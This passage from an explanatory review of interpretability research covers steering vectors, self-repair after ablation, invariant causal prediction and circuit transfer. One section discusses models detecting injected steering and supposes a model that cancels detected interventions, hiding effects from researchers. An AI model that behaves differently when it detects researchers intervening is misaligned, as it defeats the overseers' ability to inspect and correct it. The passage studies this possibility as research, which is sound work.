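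Wurgaft and colleagues had to supply the correct answers and specify whether each concept forms a loop or a line. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to learn the geometry from output distributions. The network's paths gave more natural outputs for days (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but less natural ones for letters and ages. They claim only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful, not that a true smooth manifold exists. Neither study tested traits such as sycophancy, where nobody knows the right shape in advance and the effect builds up over many words.

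### How well steering transfers

Even when steering works on average, it can fail on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They measured how the logit difference in favour of the answer showing the target trait changed as the steering strength rose from −1.5 to 1.5. In several datasets, the difference fell for nearly half of the inputs, so the vector pushed the model away from the trait. Some of the variation between inputs depended on whether that answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors.

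Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that had been easy to steer mostly stayed easy to steer, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it does not normally show.

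The activations used to build a steering vector partly predict whether it will work. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering is more reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples point in similar directions, and when the two groups are well separated. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar link between separation and steerability across several model families. Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so the success of one is weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction.

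Transfer between models is even less certain. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested up to 36 models on tasks such as translation and naming capital cities. They compared two ways of replacing worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples. A task vector is a whole activation taken from such a prompt and used to overwrite the activation in a prompt without examples. The table shows the share of model and task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the accuracy with five examples.

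| Method | At least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The scores for the best settings are optimistic because Da Silva and colleagues used those same scores to choose the settings for each combination. They also found cases that conflict with the idea that a few heads carry the task. In one Mistral model, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512.

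Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that the effects of 36 style vectors dropped significantly when researchers used them for summaries and emails. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes vectors meant to make models acknowledge cues that influence their answers. These vectors worked in Gemma-3 12B but had no effect in Qwen-3.5 9B, even though Qwen vectors from different datasets pointed in moderately similar directions.

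Steering has also succeeded in some experiments. In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a vector trained on mathematics also helped with coding. It raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved within eight attempts from 30.5% to 33.5%, and raised the share for three other models by 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points. All four models had gone through the same training procedure that produced the vectors, so the result does not establish that such a vector would help a model without that training.

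### Adding a direction and removing it

Successful steering shows that adding a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction. In the toy network y = b + ReLU(a − 2), steering a to 5 raises the output, although a doesn't affect it on natural inputs. Removing each feature on those inputs shows that the network uses only b, since setting a to 0 changes nothing and setting b to 0 removes the whole output.

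Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. To remove a set of directions, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along them:

h′ = (I − P)h

where P projects onto the space that the directions span. They counted a test as successful only if the text remained coherent.

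The two tests agreed for refusals of harmful requests. Adding a single direction, derived from 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, was enough to cause refusals, and removing it was enough to suppress them. Using more directions helped little. But different extraction methods gave distinct directions with comparable control over refusals, so passing both tests does not show that a particular direction is the one the model normally uses.

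Adding and removing directions gave conflicting results for general refusals, such as when a model is told to refuse every request. Wang and colleagues built up to five directions from pairs of refusing and helpful answers to harmless questions. In Llama, adding more directions was more effective up to about three, but removing even five did not stop refusals in any of the four settings tested. In Qwen, removing directions changed refusals but also made the text much less coherent. Removing the directions for harmful requests also did little to stop general refusals.

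The comparison is slightly uneven because Wang and colleagues tuned the layer and strength when adding directions but used a default range of middle layers when removing them. The five directions may also reflect features of written refusals rather than what leads the model to refuse.

A model may use a direction even if removing it doesn't change the output. In the toy network y = a + ReLU(b − a), a backup unit compensated for the loss of a feature that the network normally relied on.

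## Models that compensate for or detect an intervention

When a researcher removes an attention head's output from a trained language model, later components often change their own outputs and partly compensate. This self-repair makes the measured effect of the ablation smaller than the head's normal contribution. Some models will also say, when asked, that someone has altered their activations. If a model could detect interventions reliably, it might behave differently when a researcher was intervening.

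### Direct and total effects

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) distinguish two measures of an ablation's effect. The total effect is the change in the output when every later component recomputes. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep their original outputs. Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the logit difference, a later head B adds 0.5, and a neuron N subtracts 0.3 times A's contribution. If A is ablated, B adds 1.5 instead of 0.5.

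| Contribution | Unmodified run | A ablated, others held fixed | A ablated, others recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neuron N | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Logit difference | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The direct effect of the ablation is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.4. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect, so self-repair here is 1.6. N accounts for 0.6 of this because it was already cancelling that much of A's output before the ablation, a pattern called erasure. A's net contribution in the unmodified run was therefore 1.4. The other 1.0 is extra output from B that appeared only after the ablation. Someone who used the total effect to measure A's contribution would get only 0.4.

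McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 raise the original answer's logit more than before. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, stronger output from later attention layers and weaker erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though Google DeepMind had trained it without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy.

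Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. Self-repair was common but erratic. For the same head it varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution. Part of it came from the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and no later component changes its output, then

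change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5, and the ablation shortens the residual stream slightly, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Normalisation has offset more than half of the direct effect, although no other attention head or neuron has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for roughly 30% of self-repair, but treat the number as only indicative. They had first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but after this finding they warned that many cases may be "just uninteresting consequences of throwing the model off-distribution".

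### Backups or counterweights

In GPT-2 small, removing all three Name Movers, the heads that copy the correct name, lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the compensation to eight backup heads known from earlier work. These heads' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

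One way to find backup heads without knowing them in advance is to ablate each candidate twice, once with the Name Movers present and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking identified the backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the unmodified model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave 0.40, so the backup heads' response depends on which heads are missing. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, the rank correlation between the growth in effect and directly measured repair averaged only 0.12.

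Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until an ablation recruits them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing is recruited. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their value on one statement (λ = 1), through the midpoint (λ = 0), to their value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much a later component supported the correct verdict. Its contribution was close to a straight line:

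E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5. The component contributes −0.3 in the unmodified run, 0.2 when the core signal is removed, and 0.7 when the signal is reversed. γ is the same in all three cases, and the component was already opposing the core neurons before the experiment. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. A researcher who compared only the first two numbers would mistakenly think the component had started compensating in response to the removal.

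They tested 81 directions in later layers across the four models, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core signal. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. In the two-name task on GPT-2, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

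These results may be compatible with those of Gong and colleagues. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and a rise to 1.68 is consistent with a counterweight that has a positive baseline. But any two measurements lie on a line, so the rise can't distinguish a fixed slope from a switch. The straight-line result also has limits. It comes mostly from one task, the researchers chose directions linked to words such as "true" and "false", and the response levelled off beyond λ = −1.

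Ordinary ablations often go beyond that range. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 5 on its false partner. The true statement puts the neuron one unit below the midpoint of 4, but setting the neuron to zero puts it four units below, which makes the signal for "true" four times as strong instead of deleting it.

### Restarting an answer under steering

Self-repair happens within a single pass through the network. A steered model that writes a long answer can also recover in later passes, because its input then includes what it has already written. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet. They steered every token of the answer towards an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature, at a strength that gave first attempts an average score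 of about 30 out of 100. A separate model scored the answers and marked explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right".

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8% of the steered answers, it restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first, even though the steering continued throughout. For example, when steered with a feature related to body positions, it first responded to a question about probability with text about standing and sitting. It then said it had made a mistake and gave an explanation that scored 75. Four smaller models recovered in this way less than 1% of the time. There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering.

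McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that contribute to restarts. They picked 26 whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Ablating these features (setting them to zero) cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%. When they ablated random features with similar activity instead, the rate was 7.9%. On 20 new questions, ablating the 26 features lowered the rate of successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8%, but this is a difference of three answers, with about 240 in each group.

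Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, so a restart does not by itself show that the model detected the steering. The researchers took the openings of off-topic answers and let the model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. Steering therefore makes a restart less likely to happen or to succeed.

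It is less clear why the answer then stays on topic. In 447 cases, McKenzie and colleagues compared how well the steered model continued from different starting points. It scored 8.7 with no text to continue, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after its own correction. On-topic context therefore explains about half of the recovery. Some internal process may counteract the steering vector, or a sentence that rejects the wrong topic may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text.

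### Asking models whether they were steered

In 2025 Jack Lindsey told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations. Lindsey injected a steering vector in some trials and asked the models whether they detected anything, and they were sometimes right. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, repeated the test on open models with no special training for it. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa instead fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors and tested them on 121 new concepts.

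| Model | Trained to detect? | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B, before post-training | No | 40–42% | 42% | Macar and colleagues |
| Gemma3-27B | No | 10.8% | 0% | Macar and colleagues |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal direction removed | No | 63.8% | 7.3% | Macar and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 43.3% | 0% | Fonseca Rivera and Africa |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Yes | 95.5% | 0% | Fonseca Rivera and Africa |

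The first row shows why the false-positive rate matters. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma reported an injection equally often whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, could tell the two cases apart only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the direction linked to refusals sharply raised Gemma's detection rate, perhaps because post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts.

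Before fine-tuning, the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa used detected 0% to 8.1% of injections. The zero false-positive rates they report are for unmodified runs in the main test. In a separate test of injection at different token positions, Gemma 2 9B had false-positive rates of 4% to 6%.

### What the reports track

In Lindsey's design, every injection also makes the trial unusual, so a model could answer correctly by detecting that something is odd, without identifying it as an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials without an injection, in which a prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept. The table shows how often models answered that a researcher had injected a thought. In the three-option version, they could also choose "prompt manipulation".

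| Model and options | No intervention | Vector injected | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, two options | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two options | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, three options | 11.7% | 40.2% | 17.3% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often for the prompt as for a real vector. The two-option test is a little unfair, because a model that has just read that it is obsessed with sushi has no better option than "injected". Llama-3.1-70B could also answer that its prompt had been manipulated, and it chose "injected" more than twice as often for real injections as for prompts. But it called 37.6% of real injections prompt manipulation, almost as many as it called "injected". Its answers also varied a lot between concepts, and with different wording it performed near chance. The researchers had also picked the layer and strength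 that gave the most correct answers.

Singh and colleagues conclude that there is "no evidence that the reports track interventions on the model's hidden states". This is slightly too strong given the Llama-3.1-70B figures, though those figures only weakly support the view that the reports do track interventions. Singh and colleagues do not claim that models lack the ability, and they expect that training could teach models to separate the two cases.

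The work by Macar and colleagues predates this critique but is relevant to it. They traced detection in Gemma to features just after the injection point that respond to many different vectors and suppress later features favouring the answer "no". A circuit that reacts to so many vectors could be a general detector of unusual activations, as Singh and colleagues suspect.

The fine-tuned models are harder to explain in that way. After training, Gemma 2 9B correctly rejected random vectors of the same length 94% of the time. It detected about 90% of vectors with directions close to those used in training, but only 1% of vectors built with a method that gave quite different directions. Training can therefore produce a detector for a particular family of vectors. However, the control with misleading text also included a real injection, so it does not test whether text alone would cause a false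 report.

### How closely this resembles Lucas's argument

A model can compensate for an intervention without recognising it, because later layers respond only to the activations they receive. Once researchers have measured the slope of the toy network's backup unit, for example, they can predict its response to a new ablation, at least within the natural range. Lucas's households, by contrast, respond differently to the same payment depending on whether they think it is permanent.

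Detection could bring networks closer to Lucas's case. The trained Gemma 2 9B detected steering almost never below a strength of 1 and more than 90% of the time at 2. Suppose a model with these detection rates also cancelled any steering it detected, and that steering otherwise raised some score by 2 points per unit of strength. The score would rise by about 1 point at strength 0.5, which suggests a rise of 4 points at strength 2. But the average rise there would be below 0.4, because the model would cancel the steering more than 90% of the time. Tests with weak steering would not reveal this, even though the weights would be the same at both strengths.

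So far, models trained to detect steering have not behaved like this. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five were easier to steer than before training. In Gemma 2 9B, the success rate of steering rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase arose because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Fine-tuning had also made Qwen 2.5 32B less safe even without steering, raising its compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal a model uses to report steering does not affect how it chooses its answer. If so, these models do not act on what they detect, unlike Lucas's households, which are hard to predict because they act differently when they recognise a change of policy.

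## Testing whether a mechanism is invariant across datasets

Researchers can also test an explanation without changing a model's activations, by checking whether it holds on several sets of prompts. A correlation between a feature and an output should stay the same across the sets if the model computes the output from the feature, but it will probably change if it exists only because of how the prompts were written. Every activation in such a test is natural, but the test can only distinguish between explanations whose predictions differ on some of the available prompts.

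### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method. They want to know which of many measured variables X₁, …, X_p cause an outcome Y. The data come from several environments, meaning settings or datasets in which the variables have different distributions. The method assumes that for some set of variables S*, every environment follows

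Y = g(X_S*, ε)

with the same function g and the same distribution of the noise ε, which is independent of the variables in S*. The distribution of Y given those variables is then the same everywhere, much as super exogeneity requires in econometrics. To look for S*, the method goes through three steps:

1. For every possible set of variables, including the empty set, test whether the distribution of Y given that set is the same in all environments.
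2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Return only the variables that appear in every set that passed.

Suppose a researcher reads two features from a language model's activations. Feature a is 1 if the subject of the sentence is plural, and feature b is 1 if the noun nearest the verb is plural. The outcome is whether the model chooses a plural verb. Of the two features, only a affects the outcome. The model chooses a plural verb for 90% of prompts with a = 1 and 10% with a = 0, and the remaining variation comes from other details of the prompt.

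In the first prompt set, half the subjects are plural, and a and b are equal 90% of the time. In the second, 80% of the subjects are plural, and b is 1 half the time, regardless of a. The table shows how often the model chooses a plural verb.

| Variables known | First set | Second set | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 74% | No |
| a (1, then 0) | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | Yes |
| b (1, then 0) | 82%, 18% | 74%, 74% | No |
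| a and b | 90% if a = 1, 10% if a = 0 | 90% if a = 1, 10% if a = 0 | Yes |

The sets {a} and {a, b} pass. Only a appears in both, so the method returns a. In the first prompt set, b looked like a good predictor only because it usually matched a.

If half the subjects in the second prompt set are plural too, the model chooses plural verbs 50% of the time in both prompt sets, so the empty set also passes. Because the empty set contains no variables, the method returns nothing, even though b still fails clearly. The empty set also always passes when there is only one prompt set. A researcher therefore needs multiple prompt sets with different outcome distributions.

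### What the guarantee covers

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every variable the method returns belongs to S*. This is because the method returns only variables that appear in every set that passes, and S* is one of those sets unless the test wrongly rejects it.

A weak test does less harm in invariant causal prediction than in economics, where it made unstable relationships look stable. A weak test lets more wrong sets of variables pass, but the method makes claims only about variables common to every set that passes, so accepting more sets leads to fewer claims.

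Peters and colleagues checked this by simulating 1,000 datasets for each of 100 types of causal system. Their method produced a false cause at most about 5% of the time, while every other method they compared had error rates of 40% or more on some systems. But their method was the best at finding the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 systems, compared with 54 for a method that relies on non-normal data.

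The guarantee depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the environments don't change how Y arises from its causes, so all the data should come from the same version of a model, and the researcher must not sort prompts into sets by the model's answer. The second is that no unmeasured variable influences both Y and its causes, which is harder to satisfy in a neural network. In the earlier toy network, y = b + ReLU(a − 2), natural inputs always had a = b, and the output came from b. A researcher who recorded only a would find that it predicts y perfectly in every prompt set, and the method could identify a as a cause. If the researcher recorded both, {a} and {b} would each pass, and because they share no variable, the method would return nothing.

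Some natural prompts might have a ≠ b without pushing a above 2. With suitable prompt sets, the method would then correctly return b, but it would not show that steering a to 5 raises the output. This is consistent with the guarantee, which does not cover finding every cause.

The number of sets also makes the test hard to run in practice. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, and a single layer of a language model has thousands of directions. Peters and colleagues suggest first narrowing the variables to a small group that probably contains the causes.

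### Learning the invariant features

Researchers often do not know which features to list. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a related method, invariant risk minimisation, which learns the features from raw inputs such as images. It looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows in pastures and camels in deserts may learn to rely on the background. If some of the cow photographs come from city streets, a classifier that relies on grass is not optimal there, so the method should learn to use the animal's shape instead.

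Finding such features exactly is very hard, so the practical version uses a weaker condition, that multiplying the predictions by a constant would not reduce the error in any environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows how this version can fail with two features.

In their example, the outcome Y and both features are always +1 or −1. Feature 1 has the wrong sign 10% of the time in every environment. Feature 2 has the wrong sign 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. All three predictors below take their sign from feature 1, and the loss is half the average squared error.

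| Predictor | Size when features agree | Size when they disagree | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Truly invariant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Weaker condition | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The predictor that satisfies the weaker condition depends on feature 2 more than the ordinary one does, and it has the highest test loss. For a predictor f, the condition is

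E[fY] = E[f²] in each environment

The predictor has two free numbers, its size when the features agree and its size when they disagree. Each of the two environments gives one equation, and 0.96 and 0.29 solve both. Both sides of the equation change linearly with how often feature 2 is wrong, so values that solve it for two environments solve it for all of them. The predictor satisfies the condition even in the test environment, and adding more environments of this kind would not expose the problem.

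The method does work in the example that motivated it, where feature 2 was the stronger signal in training and an ordinarily trained model relied on it almost completely. But Kamath and colleagues also warn that the method is fragile when data are limited, because random variation can make a truly invariant predictor look slightly different in each sample.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a linear model, invariant risk minimization finds the right features only if there are more environments than dimensions that vary between them. In the non-linear case, the paper proves that some predictors score almost perfectly on the training objective and nearly match the invariant predictor on the training data, but have almost zero accuracy on test data in which the misleading correlations are reversed. Sutter and colleagues' flexible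 alignment maps had a similar weakness when tested on new names.

### Matching claims to evidence

Invariant causal prediction can draw causal conclusions from observations because it makes strong assumptions about the environments. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearl's division of questions into observation, intervention and counterfactuals to set out which claims interpretability experiments can support. Its main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests, which a jailbreak prompt gets past.

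| Evidence | Question | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do activations in this layer predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
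| Counterfactual | For one successful jailbreak, what change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have worked on this prompt | The change would work on other prompts |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for each. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For instance, researchers who had patched some components might call them "the circuit" for a task, although other components could have the same effect. The study inferred what each claim meant largely from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the result is evidence about wording and does not imply that half of the findings are wrong.

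Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a model with frozen weights, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. Deciding what else to hold fixed is harder. For instance, the direct and total effects of an ablation can differ widely, but each is a correct answer to a counterfactual question.

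Even a correct counterfactual for one prompt does not show what happens on others. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method cannot learn separate features for them. The data then support a group of explanations equally well, and only some of these will hold when sentiment and topic no longer change together.

### A valid explanation that names the wrong cause

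Jørgensen's *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a small example of this problem. In a simplified version, a network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. On every input studied, x₁ = x₂. The explanation that the output comes from x₂ therefore predicts the output correctly on both (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Jørgensen shows that such an explanation can also pass a formal test of causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS. The test requires every intervention on an intermediate variable in the explanation to have a corresponding intervention on the network with a matching result. But for the new input (0, 1), the explanation predicts 1 and the network outputs 0.

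One commenter replied that every causal model presupposes a set of inputs. For any explanation that fits n inputs, someone can build a network that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on the next one. Jørgensen agreed and found this unsurprising, but objected that the explanation misdescribes the network even on the original inputs, because x₂ never had any effect. Another commenter suggested adding the condition "x₁ = x₂" to the explanation. Jørgensen accepted that the predictions would then be correct, but denied that this made the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

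Both sides seem right about different uses of an explanation. To make predictions, a researcher can use the conditional version and check whether x₁ = x₂ on each new input. But finding out which of the two variables the network uses requires separating them, either by finding a natural input where they differ or by patching only one of them, as in the earlier toy network.

### Moving circuits between versions of a task

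In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The task with two names, for example, had a version with three people and one that replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". In the entity binding task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. Some variants of this task differ only in where the right answer appears in the list.

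For each variant they found a circuit from 600 prompts using a form of attribution patching, and kept the 5% of connections between components with the highest scores. They tested it on 200 other prompts, replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from a different prompt. The score is

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m is the logit difference with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact, or with the whole model intact. A score of 1 matches the whole model.

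A circuit can score lower on a new variant just because that variant is harder to explain. The researchers therefore compared the transferred circuit with the circuit found on the new variant, using the same test prompts. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the transferred circuit's score was lower by more than a noise floor. To estimate the floor for a variant, they drew two random resamples of its test prompts, recorded the difference between the circuit's two scores, repeated this 2,000 times, and took the 95th percentile of the differences. The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a median of 5.6. For each pair of variants, they used the larger floor.

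| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 32% of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. In Qwen, the circuit for answers in the first position scored 0.27 on prompts with the answer in the eighth position, while the eighth-position circuit scored 0.93. On prompts with the answer in the first position, the eighth-position circuit scored 1.22, higher than the first-position circuit's 0.80. Rai and colleagues say that one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap.

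They regard failure in both directions as the strongest evidence that two mechanisms differ. The clearest case is the change from names to letters, where each circuit failed on the other's prompts in all three models. In GPT-2, the name circuit scored 56% on the letter prompts, while the letter circuit scored 83%. On the name prompts, the letter circuit scored 60% and the name circuit 73%.

At least one of the seven cases is much weaker. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth position scored 96% on third-position prompts, and the third position's own circuit scored 108%. The rule counts this as a failure, although 96% is closer to the whole model's behaviour. The rule also counts scores far above 100% as successes. A circuit found on prompts with eight objects scored 198% on prompts with two, nearly doubling the model's preference for the right answer.

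The noise floor also accounts only for the choice of test prompts, not for the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. When the researchers found circuits from two separate halves of the same variant's prompts, the circuits shared only 58% of the connections that appeared in either. Circuits from different variants typically shared 54% if they transferred both ways and 45% if they failed both ways. Much of the difference between circuits would therefore appear even without a change of variant. The discovery method can also miss better circuits. In GPT-2, the circuit found for passive sentences scored 0.52 on its own test prompts, while a circuit from an active variant scored 0.85 on them.

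Failure in both directions therefore shows that neither circuit completely describes how the model handles both variants, but the model may still use related mechanisms for them. The seven failing pairs shared 30% to 48% of their connections, while random circuits of this size would share only 2.6%. The model might, for instance, handle names and letters with different early components and then use the same later ones.

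### A circuit that works everywhere can be a mixture

A circuit that does well on several datasets may not be a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues found circuits in Llama separately using addition prompts, entity binding prompts, and an equal mixture of the two.

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
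| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity binding circuit. The search had mostly combined two circuits into one, and this could not be detected from the scores. This also happened in most other combinations of task and model. Good scores on every dataset are therefore weak evidence of an invariant mechanism if researchers pool the datasets before looking for a circuit. Finding a circuit on one dataset and testing it on the rest is more informative.

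Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for each group. In all seven pairs that failed both ways, this grouping mostly separated the two variants without using their labels. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

### Circuits that survive small changes to a dataset

Another approach is to keep only the parts of a circuit that do not depend on a few particular examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, did this mainly for image classifiers, with a separate circuit for each class of image, such as "African crocodile". Their procedure was:

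1. Make 1,000 random versions of the dataset, deleting each image with probability 0.6.
2. Find a circuit on each version.
3. Include a neuron if more than 95% of the circuits contain it. Leave out the rest, including neurons on which the circuits disagree.

With a deletion probability p and a voting threshold τ, a theorem guarantees that the decisions on which the circuits agreed stay the same after up to r changes to the dataset, where

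r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives 1.17, so r = 1. The guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one image, but not switching to a different dataset, so the researchers tested that separately. They found circuits in the classifier ResNet-101 using ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured the circuits' accuracy on four collections whose images are distributed differently from ImageNet's.

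| Images | Whole model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The certified circuits were also smaller. On ImageNet, the best ones kept 34% of the neurons, compared with 70% for the best ordinary circuits.

These accuracies are hard to interpret because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles. This may partly explain why the circuits did so much better than the whole model, which had to choose among all the classes without a hint. The test also set everything outside the circuit to zero, which made worse circuits look better in Geng and colleagues' experiments on language models.

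Anani and colleagues also reran the search on each shifted collection and compared the new circuits with the originals. This tests invariance more directly, because it shows whether the search finds the same neurons again. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, and their overlap varied less between classes. The exception was ImageNet-O, where overlap varied widely for both kinds. The method itself produces some of the improvement, because it removes neurons whose selection changes from sample to sample. But the deletions only removed images from one collection at a time, so the greater overlap between collections is still some evidence that the remaining neurons matter for more than one kind of photograph.

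### Two mechanisms with the same output

Tests on new datasets work when a wrong explanation eventually makes a wrong prediction. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* studies a harder case, in which two mechanisms give the same output even on the new inputs. It uses a test for prime numbers as an example.

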